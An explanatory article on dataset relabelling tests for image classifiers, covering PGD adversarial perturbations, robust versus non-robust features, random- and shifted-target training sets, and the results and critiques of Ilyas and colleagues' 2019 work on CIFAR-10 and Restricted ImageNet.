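# Dataset relabelling tests for whether a classifier generalises through robust or non-robust features

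## Adversarial perturbations and the two kinds of feature

A dataset relabelling test is an experiment to find out what an image classifier relies on when it labels new pictures correctly. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". Robust features are properties of a picture that still indicate its category after any small change to the pixels. Non-robust features indicate the category in an unaltered picture, but a change too small for a person to notice can make them indicate a different one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test, which trains a classifier on subtly altered images whose labels look wrong to a person.

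### Classifiers and CIFAR-10

A modern image classifier is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns a score for each category, or class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm runs the network on a training set of labelled images, computes a loss (a number that is high when the scores fit the labels badly) and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Researchers then run the network on a test set of images from the same source that were not used in training. The share it labels correctly is its test accuracy, and a network with high test accuracy is said to generalise.

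Much of the work on relabelling uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton put together. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, divided equally among ten classes. The classes, numbered 0 to 9, are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Because they are equal in size and do not overlap, random guessing scores 10%. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 values.

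### Perturbations and how to find them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, designed to make a particular classifier mislabel it. In a targeted attack, the attacker also picks which wrong label the classifier should give, such as "airplane" for a photograph of a dog.

The size of a perturbation is commonly measured in one of two ways. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to their 3,072 numbers. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. In either case the attacker must stay within a limit, ε. Ilyas and colleagues set ε = 0.5 in the L2 norm for CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over the image, each number can move by about 0.009, which is a little over two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary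 image file. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used an L∞ limit of 8/255, which lets every number move by up to eight steps, and also an L2 limit of 2.5, five times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used. Results obtained at such different limits are not directly comparable.

The standard way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For a targeted attack it goes like this:

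1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the target class with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number changed slightly.
3. Take a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. Under an L2 limit the step has a fixed length. Under an L∞ limit every number moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
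4. If the image has now moved further than ε from the original, bring it back to the nearest permitted point. Under L2 this means shrinking the total change to length ε, and under L∞ it means clipping each number to within ε of where it began.
5. Repeat from the second step.

For the L∞ case, with step size α and target class c, one round is

x_next = Π( x_now − α · sign(∇L(x_now, c)) ),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient with respect to the pixels, and Π the operation that brings the image back inside the limit. An untargeted attack climbs the loss for the true label instead, so the minus becomes a plus. Ilyas and colleagues ran 100 rounds with a step of 0.1 to build their relabelled images. Nakkiran ran ten.

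PGD can miss the worst perturbation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested for this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as a sign that no other gradient-based method would do much better, but they acknowledged that an isolated, far worse perturbation might exist. A classifier's accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

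### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training minimises the average loss on images as they come. Mądry and colleagues proposed minimising the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for an image with label y, S for the set of allowed perturbations and E for the average over the data. In practice, adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of images against the current parameters, then updates those parameters on the perturbed images with their true labels. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) still describes PGD as the most widely used method for the inner search.

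Adversarial training works, at a price. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under their strongest L∞ attacks. Ilyas and colleagues, working with L2 limits, measured both kinds of network on the CIFAR-10 test set:

| Training | Clean images | Attacked, ε = 0.25 | Attacked, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

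The standard network is over four percentage points more accurate than the adversarially trained one on unperturbed inputs, but it gets nothing right under attack. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this difference to the features each network learns. They argue that standard training picks up any feature that predicts the label, while adversarial training steers the network away from features an attacker can reverse.

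### The 2019 definitions

To make that reading precise, Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature as any function f that takes an image and returns a number. A measure of how furry the animal in an image is would qualify, if someone could compute it. They stated their definitions for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and noted that extending them to more classes is straightforward. They also rescaled every feature to have mean zero and variance one over the data, so that multiplying a feature by ten would not make it look stronger.

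A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign. The condition requires this product to average at least ρ, so the feature and the label must agree on average. After the rescaling, the average product cannot exceed 1.

A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ > 0, if

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

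Δ(x) is the set of perturbations allowed for image x, and "inf" is the lowest value an attacker can reach using those perturbations. The attacker perturbs each image separately, and the feature must still agree with the label on average over the perturbed images.

A feature is *useful but non-robust* if it meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Failing at γ = 0 means that the worst-case average is negative, so the attacker can not only weaken the feature's correlation with the true label but also make it negative.

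In an artificial example, an "image" consists of two numbers, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. Cats have label +1 and dogs −1, in equal numbers. The first number, x₁, is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to illustrate a robust feature. The feature f₁ = x₁ has usefulness 1. The attacker can pull a cat down to 0.9 or a dog up to −0.9, so the worst-case average of label times feature is 0.9, and f₁ is robustly useful.

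Now let the second number, x₂, be +0.05 for every cat and −0.05 for every dog. Rescaling to variance one gives f₂ = 20 · x₂, whose usefulness is again 1. But a change of 0.1 can move a cat from +0.05 to −0.05, the dogs' value. The worst-case average is therefore −1, so f₂ is useful but non-robust. For linear features such as these, worst-case usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus ε times the feature's sensitivity, which is how far the feature can move per unit of permitted change (Goh, 2019, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*). This gives 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 for f₁ and 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1 for f₂.

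Real photographs have no single pixel like x₂, but many very weak hints can together have the same effect. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-sized image is on average 0.01 higher for cats than the midpoint and 0.01 lower for dogs, with independent random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.2. Guessing the animal from any one number is right about 52% of the time. Guessing from their sum is right about 99.7% of the time, because the noise largely cancels while the hints add up. An attacker with the L∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, can shift every number by three times the size of the hint and reverse the sum. Goh found something similar in CIFAR-10's images of trucks and frogs. Among the main directions in which they vary, he saw none that was both useful and non-robust by itself, but he could build such a feature by adding up many fragile ones.

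### Where the definitions are too loose

Goh also showed that the definition includes features that nobody would want to call non-robust. We can add a third number to the toy images, x₃, which is +0.01 or −0.01 at random and unrelated to the animal, and combine it with the robust number to get f₃ = (x₁ + 100 · x₃)/√2. The usefulness of f₃ is about 0.71, and an attacker can lower it to about −6.4, almost entirely by changing x₃. The definition therefore classes f₃ as useful but non-robust, even though all its information about the animal comes from the robust x₁. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their framework permits this, but argue that their experimental results rule it out as the explanation.

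Nakkiran objects more fundamentally that the definition of a non-robust feature is "vacuous", because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. In the toy case, take a function that equals x₁ when x₁ is exactly +1 or −1 and has the opposite sign everywhere else. It matches x₁ on every real image, but even the smallest change to x₁ flips its sign. The existence of useful non-robust features in this formal sense is therefore not a discovery. The important question is whether networks trained in the ordinary way come to depend on such features.

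Robust and non-robust features may not be cleanly separate inside a real network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features depend on the same patterns that more robust features capture. If so, "robust" and "non-robust" may describe two ways of reading the same pattern rather than two separate sources of evidence.

### Why test accuracy cannot separate them

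For the toy images, one classifier could predict "cat" when x₁ is positive, and another when x₂ is positive. Both would score 100% on any clean test set, because x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign in clean images, so collecting more of these images cannot distinguish the classifiers. Standard training does not favour x₁ either, because the loss measures only how well the classifier predicts the label.

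Attacking the classifiers tells these two apart, since the first stays at 100% and the second falls to 0%, but the scores don't show why a classifier fails. Suppose a third classifier labels an image "cat" when x₁ + 50 · x₃ is positive. On clean images the random term contributes at most 0.5 and never outweighs x₁, so this classifier also scores 100%. Under attack it drops to 0%, because a change of 0.1 in x₃ moves the total by 5. Both scores match those of the classifier that uses x₂, but this one is vulnerable because it puts a large weight on noise, whereas x₂ really does distinguish cats from dogs.

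To test whether a classifier generalises through robust or non-robust features, an experiment has to make the two kinds of feature point to different labels, then check which kind the classifier uses to classify clean images. The relabelling procedure creates this conflict by labelling each perturbed image to match the perturbation rather than the visible object.

Adversarial perturbations might exploit quirks of one trained model, as with x₃, or patterns that really predict the class, as with x₂. Ilyas and colleagues describe the earlier literature as leaning towards quirks, which researchers attributed to the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions or to accidents of the training sample. If perturbations exploit only quirks, then building better models, for example ones that overfit less, might be enough to achieve robustness, as Engstrom and colleagues point out. If they exploit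 predictive patterns, a more accurate model may be just as easy to fool, and its designers would have to keep it from using some patterns that help it classify correctly.

Both can be true of different perturbations, and Engstrom and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The question is still open. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines the hypothesis that the vulnerability comes from how networks store information. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them share internal dimensions, so changing one feature disturbs others, and an attacker may be able to exploit that interference.

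## How the relabelled training set is built and scored

Ilyas and colleagues trained a second network on the perturbations to test whether they contain predictive patterns or only quirks of the first network. This training should help the second network classify ordinary photographs correctly only if the perturbations contain predictive patterns.

### The construction step by step

1. Train a network on the original images and labels in the ordinary way. This network is the *source model*.
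2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Run a targeted attack on the source model. The attack searches within the limit ε for a version of the image that the model assigns to the target class as confidently as possible.
4. Store the perturbed image with the target class as its label, and discard the true label.
5. Train a *new classifier* from scratch on the stored images and labels alone, using standard training.
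6. Test the new classifier on clean images, meaning unaltered images from the original test set.

In symbols, the attack on an image x with target t looks for

x_adv = arg min over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(x′, t),

where L is the source model's loss, and the new training set consists of the pairs (x_adv, t). The new classifier never has access to the source model's parameters. Anything it learns from the source model has to reach it through the perturbed pixels and the target labels.

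Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. Restricted ImageNet merges categories from the much larger ImageNet into nine broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". The L2 limit was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. Spread evenly over an image, the two limits allow similar changes to each pixel value, because ImageNet pictures have many more pixels. At their usual size of 224 by 224, a change of length 3 moves each value by about two brightness steps out of 255.

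For both datasets, the attack took 100 steps of length 0.1. Moving in a straight line, it would reach the CIFAR-10 limit after five steps and the Restricted ImageNet limit after thirty. The attack continues even after it reaches the limit or the source model first predicts the target class. It uses the remaining steps to search for images within the limit that have an even lower loss, so the source model often ends up assigning a very high probability to the wrong class.

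The 2019 procedure stores every image, including any on which the attack fails. Failures are rare when the perturbation limit is large. In Nakkiran's replication, ordinary PGD reached the target class more than 99% of the time. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to five sets of small medical images, with an L∞ limit of 4/255 and 100 steps of PGD, but kept only the training images that the source model had originally classified correctly. It also avoided networks pretrained on other images, because they would bring in features from outside the relabelled set.

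### Training without a usable validation set

Researchers normally set aside part of the training data as a validation set, which they use to choose training settings and decide when to stop. A validation set taken from the relabelled images has the same odd labels as the rest. If every cat in it is labelled "deer", a classifier that has learned to call cats deer will do very well on it but badly on the real task. Ilyas and colleagues therefore reported the accuracy at the end of training rather than the best accuracy reached during training.

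The search for good training settings covered three learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), two batch sizes, and two further options that could each be on or off, for 24 combinations in total. The settings chosen for CIFAR-10 differ between the two versions of the test described below. One version used a learning rate of 0.01 with data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), and the other used a rate of 0.1 without it. The training settings, as well as the labels, may therefore contribute to any gap between the two scores.

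### Random and shifted targets

There are two ways to choose the target classes in the second step. In the *random-target set*, each image gets a random target class. In the *shifted-target set*, every image of class y gets the target y + 1, and the last class wraps round to the first. In CIFAR-10, cat images get the target "deer", deer images get "dog", and truck images get "airplane". Any other fixed reassignment of the classes would serve the same purpose.

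Ilyas and colleagues drew their random targets from all ten classes, including the true one, so on average about 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images keep a correct label. Before the attack, the visible object still carries no information about the label, because a cat is as likely to be labelled "ship" or "frog" as "cat". *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) uses a variant in which the target must differ from the true class. The visible object then carries a little misleading information, because an image that looks like a cat is never labelled "cat".

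With shifted targets, the visible object predicts the label perfectly during training, because everything that looks like a cat has the label "deer". A classifier that learns this rule will get clean test images wrong.

For two classes, with the assigned label t equal to +1 or −1, Ilyas and colleagues stated what they wanted each set to achieve in terms of the average of t · f(x), the agreement between a feature f and the assigned label:

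| Feature, as judged on ordinary images | Random-target set | Shifted-target set |
|---|---|---|
| Useful and non-robust | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Useful and robust | About 0 | Below 0 |
| Not useful | About 0 | Any value |

The last cell can take any value because a feature that does not predict the class in ordinary images cannot raise the score on clean test images, however well it predicts the labels in the relabelled set. The procedure meets these conditions only approximately, since the attack acts on whichever features one trained network uses.

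In the toy images from the previous section, x₁ is the robust number, x₂ is the fragile one, and the attacker may change each by 0.1. With only two classes, the shifted target of "cat" is "dog", and vice versa. The attack turns a cat at (1, 0.05) into (0.9, −0.05), which goes into the training set as a "dog", and it turns a dog at (−1, −0.05) into (−0.9, 0.05), which goes in as a "cat". Both numbers now predict the label without error, but the rule for x₁ is reversed, so a negative x₁ means "cat". On clean images, a classifier that learned this reversed rule gets every animal wrong, while one that learned the rule for x₂ gets every animal right.

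With random targets, x₁ has an average agreement of 0 with the assigned label before the attack. The attack moves x₁ by 0.1 towards the target, which raises the average to 0.1. This effect is called leakage, because a robust feature is now weakly correlated with the assigned label and a new classifier could learn from it. Engstrom and colleagues cite possible leakage as a main reason for designing the shifted-target set, and *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that it accounts for part of the random-target score. With shifted targets, the attack only changes the agreement from −1 to −0.9, so x₁ still points strongly away from the assigned label.

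### Telling predictive patterns from quirks

Unlike accuracy under attack, relabelling can also distinguish a classifier that depends on x₂ from one that puts a large weight on the random number x₃.

Suppose the source model predicts "cat" when x₁ + 50 · x₃ is positive. The attack lowers x₃ by 0.1 to turn a cat into a "dog", and raises it by 0.1 to turn a dog into a "cat". In the relabelled set, x₃ is therefore close to +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog", so a new classifier can fit the labels perfectly using x₃. On clean images x₃ is random again, so this classifier is right half the time, no better than guessing. If the new classifier learns the backwards rule for x₁ instead, it is wrong on every clean image.

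Goh was surprised that the experiment with shifted targets distinguishes the two cases, since the 2019 definition does not. Engstrom and colleagues explain, as in the example, that the attack reverses only the useless part of such a mixed feature and leaves the useful part attached to the wrong label.

### One photograph from start to finish

Under the shifted-target rule, a photograph of a cat in the CIFAR-10 training set has the target "deer". After 100 steps of PGD, the photograph has changed by at most 0.5 in L2, and a person still sees a cat. The source model now predicts "deer", so the features it uses to recognise deer must be present in some form. The altered photograph is added to the new training set with the label "deer".

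The new classifier can fit this label in two ways. It can learn that a cat's shape means "deer", which also works for the other 4,999 cats. Or it can learn that the faint pattern added by the attack means "deer", which works because every image labelled "deer" contains a version of that pattern.

The new classifier then receives a clean photograph of another cat, which has both a cat's shape and the faint patterns cats naturally have. During training, the cat's shape always came with the label "deer". The faint cat pattern came with the label "cat", because the attack had added it to 5,000 pictures of birds, the class before "cat" in the list. The classifier will therefore predict "deer" if it relies on shape and "cat" if it relies on the faint pattern.

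If the target label were chosen at random, the same training photograph might have been labelled "ship" and altered to match. Cats would then be spread across all ten labels, so apart from leakage, only the faint patterns would help a classifier predict the label.

### The two scores

The *correct-label score* is the share of clean test images for which the new classifier gives the true label y. The *shifted-label score* is the share for which it gives y + 1. Both come from the same predictions on the same images, so computing the second requires no further training. For CIFAR-10 the main possibilities are these:

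| What the new classifier relies on | Random targets: correct-label score | Shifted targets: correct-label score | Shifted targets: shifted-label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features that the attack reversed | High | High | Low |
| Robust features | About 10%, or more with leakage | Close to 0% | High |
| Neither | About 10% | About 10% | About 10% |

A classifier that ignores the perturbations can only guess when the targets are random, but when they are shifted it learns a consistently wrong rule and scores below chance. Scoring well above 10% on the correct labels is therefore harder with shifted targets, because the classifier has to learn the faint patterns even though a rule that looks easier fits the training labels equally well.

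No prediction can match both y and y + 1, so the two scores add up to at most 100%. The remainder is the share of test images that the classifier assigned to one of the other eight classes. Ilyas and colleagues report a correct-label score of 43.7% and a shifted-label score of 16.2% for CIFAR-10, which leaves 40.1%.

A rough calculation shows how much of each score could be luck. Suppose that a share n of the predictions follows the reversed non-robust features without error, a share r follows the robust features, and a share g consists of guesses spread evenly over the ten classes. Then

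correct-label score = n + g/10,
shifted-label score = r + g/10,
remainder = 8g/10.

A remainder of 40.1% gives g ≈ 50%, n ≈ 39% and r ≈ 11%. On these assumptions, chance adds about five points to each score, and the preference for the non-robust features looks somewhat stronger than it does in the raw scores.

Real errors are less evenly spread, because classifiers tend to confuse classes that look alike, and some of these are neighbours in the CIFAR-10 list. If a classifier mistakes a clean deer for a dog because both have four legs, the mistake counts towards the shifted-label score, even if the classifier never learned the rule that deer are "dogs". The remainder also includes images in which the shape and the faint pattern pointed to different classes and the classifier chose a third, as well as images whose natural patterns are too weak for a classifier trained on perturbed ones.

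### When the classes are uneven

The 10% baseline holds for CIFAR-10 because its ten classes are equally large, but the classes in Restricted ImageNet differ in size. Its "dog" class merges 118 of the dataset's 203 ImageNet categories, while its "frog" class merges only three. If every category supplies equally many test images, a classifier that always predicts "dog" is right 58% of the time.

Random targets remove this advantage because they come up equally often, so training on them doesn't bias a new classifier towards "dog". Shifted targets move the advantage to another label. If the classes are numbered in the order Ilyas and colleagues list them, dogs become "cat", and 58% of the training labels are "cat". A program that answers "cat" whatever the image scores 58% on the shifted labels and about 2.5% on the correct ones. On uneven data, a high shifted-label score is therefore weak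 evidence of reliance on robust features.

Mouton and colleagues dealt with uneven class sizes by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. A classifier that always gives the same answer or guesses at random gets a balanced accuracy of 100% divided by the number of classes, which is about 11% for their medical image set with nine classes and 50% for the one with two. With two classes, every wrong answer is the shifted label, so there is no remainder.

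### Unreversed features in the shifted-label score

The shifted-label score measures reliance on every feature that still points to the original class after the attack, which can include non-robust features as well as robust ones. The attack only has to change the source model's prediction, so it may leave some non-robust features unchanged, either because the source model does not use them or because the attack did not need to reverse them. In a cat image relabelled "deer", such a feature still indicates a cat, and the new classifier learns to associate it with "deer".

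Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often attacks leave predictive features unchanged. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting values and compared the copies' average predictions for each image before and after the attack. They divided the difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the attack changed the copies' predictions about as much as switching to a clean image of the other class would, and a value near 0 means that the predictions barely changed. For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 3/255, 39.6% of the successful attacks had a value below 0.1, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Weak attacks thus often exploit a weakness specific to the attacked network, while stronger attacks nearly always alter features that the copies also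 use.

Crawford and colleagues also estimated the smallest L2 change that alters these shared features in an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. It averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The 2019 limit of 0.5 is less than one standard deviation above that average, so it was probably too small to alter the features in a sizeable minority of images. Some of the shifted-label score that Ilyas and colleagues measured may therefore come from fragile features that their attack did not alter.

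The limit on the length of the change also determines which features count as robust. A feature that still predicts the label after any change of length 0.5 may not do so after one of length 2.5, the limit in Nakkiran's L2 experiments, so the same feature can count as robust in one experiment and non-robust in the other.

Robust and non-robust features may not divide cleanly at any limit on perturbation size. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* tested new classifiers, trained on random-target and permuted-target sets, on images designed to contain only robust features. The researchers made each image by altering an unrelated test picture until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as the image they wanted to copy. A classifier that had learned only separate, non-robust features should do no better than guessing on these images. On a nine-class version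 of ImageNet, with copies made from a network trained against changes of length 0.25, the random-target classifier scored 24.6% and the permuted-target classifier 21.8%, compared with about 11% for guessing. On the matching CIFAR-10 images, they scored 22.1% and 12.8%, the latter barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The ImageNet scores in particular suggest that some of what a new classifier learns from perturbations is a fragile part of a robust pattern, such as a detail of a dog's nose.

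### Signals stronger than in nature

The attack keeps lowering the loss after the source model's prediction has changed, so the perturbed image may contain more of the target class's faint pattern than a real photograph of that class does. In the earlier example with 3,072 weak hints, lowering every number in a cat picture by 0.031 moves the average from +0.01 to −0.021. A real dog picture averages −0.01, so the perturbed picture is about twice as far from zero.

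Exaggerating the pattern can raise or lower the correct-label score. The exaggerated pattern is easier to learn than the natural one, so a new classifier is more likely to rely on it. But the classifier may then fail to recognise the pattern at its natural strength in the test images.

The score also depends on which patterns the attack uses. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) compared ordinary perturbations, which the attack computes separately for each image, with universal ones, where a single pattern has to work on many images. With random targets, the best new classifier scored 74.5% after training on ordinary perturbations and 23.2% after training on universal ones. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* found that the score also changed with how long the source model had been trained. A low score may therefore mean only that a particular attack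 on a particular source model used few of the predictive patterns in the data. A high score is more informative, at least with shifted targets, because the new classifier could not have learned to label clean images correctly unless the perturbations contained patterns that predict the classes of those images.

### Learning under conflict

Engstrom and colleagues say that the two scores can quantify a model's preference between robust and non-robust features. The scores measure this preference only in a network trained on images where the two kinds of feature disagreed and where an attack had altered the strength of one of them. In an ordinary training set the features don't disagree in this way, so a network can use the cat's shape and the faint cat pattern together, and the two scores don't measure how much weight it gives to each.

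The scores cannot be read as shares of ordinary accuracy, because either robust or non-robust features alone are often enough to classify the same image correctly. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, Mouton and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 88.55% for a network with ordinary training, 76.08% for an adversarially trained network, which relies mainly on robust features, and 59.24% for a new classifier trained on the random-target set. The last two figures add up to far more than the first.

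## The original results and the check for leaked robust features

Ilyas and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, with random and with shifted targets. For comparison, they also trained a network on the original images and labels. On clean test images with the true labels, the networks scored as follows:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 95.3% | 96.6% |
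| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10, but a training set without perturbations is a better baseline for shifted targets. Shifting the labels of unaltered images only renames the classes, so a network trained on ordinary cats labelled "deer" and ordinary deer labelled "dog" should give about 95% of clean test images the shifted label and less than 5% the correct one. Adding perturbations of about two brightness steps per pixel value to the training images raised the share labelled correctly to 43.7%.

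The researchers did not tune ε to reach these scores. They observed informally that accuracy is zero at ε = 0, where the images simply have wrong labels, then rises with ε and levels off at an ε slightly above the one they used.

The Restricted ImageNet scores are higher, but they are harder to judge because the classes are uneven. If about 58% of the test images are dogs, a classifier that recognised only dogs could score about 58%, and at least six points of the 64.4% would have to come from the other eight classes. The random-target classifier did much better on those eight classes, which make up about 42% of the images. The images it labelled correctly in them must amount to at least 30% of all test images.

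On both datasets, the shifted-target score is roughly 20 points below the random-target score. Shifted targets give the new classifier a competing rule to learn, and they also remove any help from leaked robust features. The training settings also differed. On CIFAR-10, only the random-target classifier trained with data augmentation. On Restricted ImageNet, neither classifier did, yet the gap was slightly larger, so augmentation is probably not the main cause. The learning rates still differed there, at 0.01 for random targets and 0.05 for shifted ones.

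### Could the scores be luck?

With 10,000 test images, random variation typically moves a score in this range by about half a percentage point. If someone tried 24 equally good combinations of training settings, the number in the grid search by Ilyas and colleagues, and kept the best test score, the result would be about one point too high. Researchers have also reused the same CIFAR-10 test images for many years, so common training methods may suit those images unusually well.

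Ilyas and colleagues therefore also tested their classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 newer photographs that another team collected to test CIFAR-10 networks. The shifted-target classifier scored 44%, no lower than on CIFAR-10. The random-target classifier scored 55%, eight points lower than on CIFAR-10. That drop is not unusual, since common networks with ordinary training fall from about 93% to 85%.

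The researchers also plotted test accuracy during training for both kinds of target and for standard and adversarially trained source models. The published scores are from the end of training. Without a usable validation set, choosing the peak of each curve instead would have meant using the test labels to pick the result.

Other researchers have since reproduced the main results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each obtained the shifted-target effect with his own code. Crawford and colleagues replicated the results for both kinds of target in 2026. The effect also occurs when the new classifier has a different architecture from the source model.

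### The two scores compared

A correct-label score of 43.7% leaves 56.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images unexplained. Ilyas and colleagues examined these by scoring the same predictions against the shifted labels. They also built another shifted-target set, this time computing the perturbations against an adversarially trained source model, and scored a classifier trained on that set in the same way:

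| Source model | Correct-label score | Shifted-label score | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.7% | 16.2% | 40.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.8% | 65.5% | 28.7% |

With the standard source model, the new classifier gave 4,370 of the 10,000 test images their true label and 1,620 the next label in the list. Of these 5,990 answers, 73% were the true label, even though rules based on shape would have fitted every training label.

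Engstrom and colleagues use this comparison to answer the suggestion that PGD adds only a faint trace of the target class as a by-product. They argue that if the trace were faint, the new classifier should still have relied mostly on the robust features and given mostly shifted labels. It did the opposite, though this preference has been shown only for training on the relabelled images.

### Why the adversarially trained source model is a control

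An adversarially trained network relies mainly on robust features, so PGD has few non-robust ones to reverse. An attack of length 0.5 lowers this network's test accuracy by only about 20 points, even when any wrong answer counts as a success. Making the network choose one particular wrong class is harder, so the source model probably still classified most of the altered cats as cats when they entered the new training set labelled "deer".

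In that set, the visible animal is the most dependable clue to the label. A classifier trained on the set learned the shifted rule and gave 65.5% of the clean test images the next label in the list. It labelled 5.8% correctly, which is worse than guessing.

The two sets contain the same photographs with the same shifted labels, and PGD altered the images in both. The correct-label score was high only when the source model had many non-robust features for the attack to reverse. If networks resisted learning systematically wrong labels, or if any small change to the pixels prevented that learning, the score should have been high for both source models.

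The control also shows that a classifier can learn to call cats "deer" and get a high shifted-label score, so the 16.2% obtained with the standard source model isn't low merely because the rule is hard to learn. With the same rough correction for guessing as before, replacing the standard source model with the adversarially trained one lowers the share of predictions that follow reversed non-robust features from about 39% to 2%. The share that follows robust features rises from about 11% to 62%.

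Even so, 65.5% is far below the roughly 95% expected from renaming the classes of unaltered images. The perturbations must have interfered with learning the shifted rule, even though the classifier did not learn the correct one from them. Ilyas and colleagues conclude only that this set lacks *strongly* predictive non-robust features. It may contain weak ones, because the 20-point loss under attack shows that adversarial training does not remove every fragile feature.

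The comparison is an imperfect control because it changes two things at once. The standard source model has more fragile features than the adversarially trained one and is also much easier to fool. The two rows of scores therefore can't show whether every attack that fools its source model would teach a new classifier something useful. Testing that would require perturbations that fool a standard network without altering any predictive feature.

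### Copying features instead of aiming at a class

Ilyas and colleagues ran a companion experiment in which the choice of source model also determined what a new classifier learned. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another training image at random as a starting point. They then altered the starting image until the last internal layer of the source model, just before the class scores, responded to it in nearly the same way as to the first image. The altered image received the first image's label. They did this once with a standard source model and once with an adversarially trained one, and gave both new classifiers standard training:

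| Source model | Clean images | Attacked, ε = 0.25 | Attacked, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

With the standard source model, the altered images tended to look like their starting points, so most of the labels seemed wrong to a person. A classifier trained on them still recognised most clean photographs but had almost no resistance to attack. With the adversarially trained source model, the altered images resembled the pictures whose labels they received, and the new classifier was fairly resistant. Both classifiers had standard training, so the difference in resistance must come from the images.

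The 87.68% is well above the 63.3% for random targets, but the two experiments differ in ways that matter here. Copying the response to a real photograph transfers everything the last layer represents about that photograph, whereas a targeted attack only has to make one class score high. Copying also has no fixed ε. The starting image is random, so its robust features do not point to a wrong label as they do with shifted targets. Any weak robust features carried over from the copied image could therefore help the new classifier.

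### What the results imply for overfitting

Ilyas and colleagues also used their results to argue against Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin's "boundary tilting" explanation. On this account, a network's boundary between two classes can extend into regions that contain no real images while staying close to the real ones, so an attacker needs to change an image only slightly to cross it. Tanay and Griffin saw this as a form of overfitting and suggested that better regularisation (training methods that discourage overfitting) might fix it.

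If perturbations only pushed images across the boundary into an empty region, they would be quirks of the source model, and a new classifier could learn nothing from them that helps with clean photographs. The shifted-target score of 43.7% is hard to reconcile with this being true of all perturbations.

### How leakage works

For random targets, leakage could explain the high score without any non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature like x₁ in the toy images, +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by 0.1. If half the animals of each kind receive the target "cat" (+1) and half "dog" (−1), the attack has these effects:

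| Animal | Target | Feature after the attack | Target × feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat (+1) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cat | Dog (−1) | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Cat (+1) | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog (−1) | −1.1 | 1.1 |

The last column averages +0.1. If every target is the opposite animal, only the two middle rows occur, and the average is −0.9.

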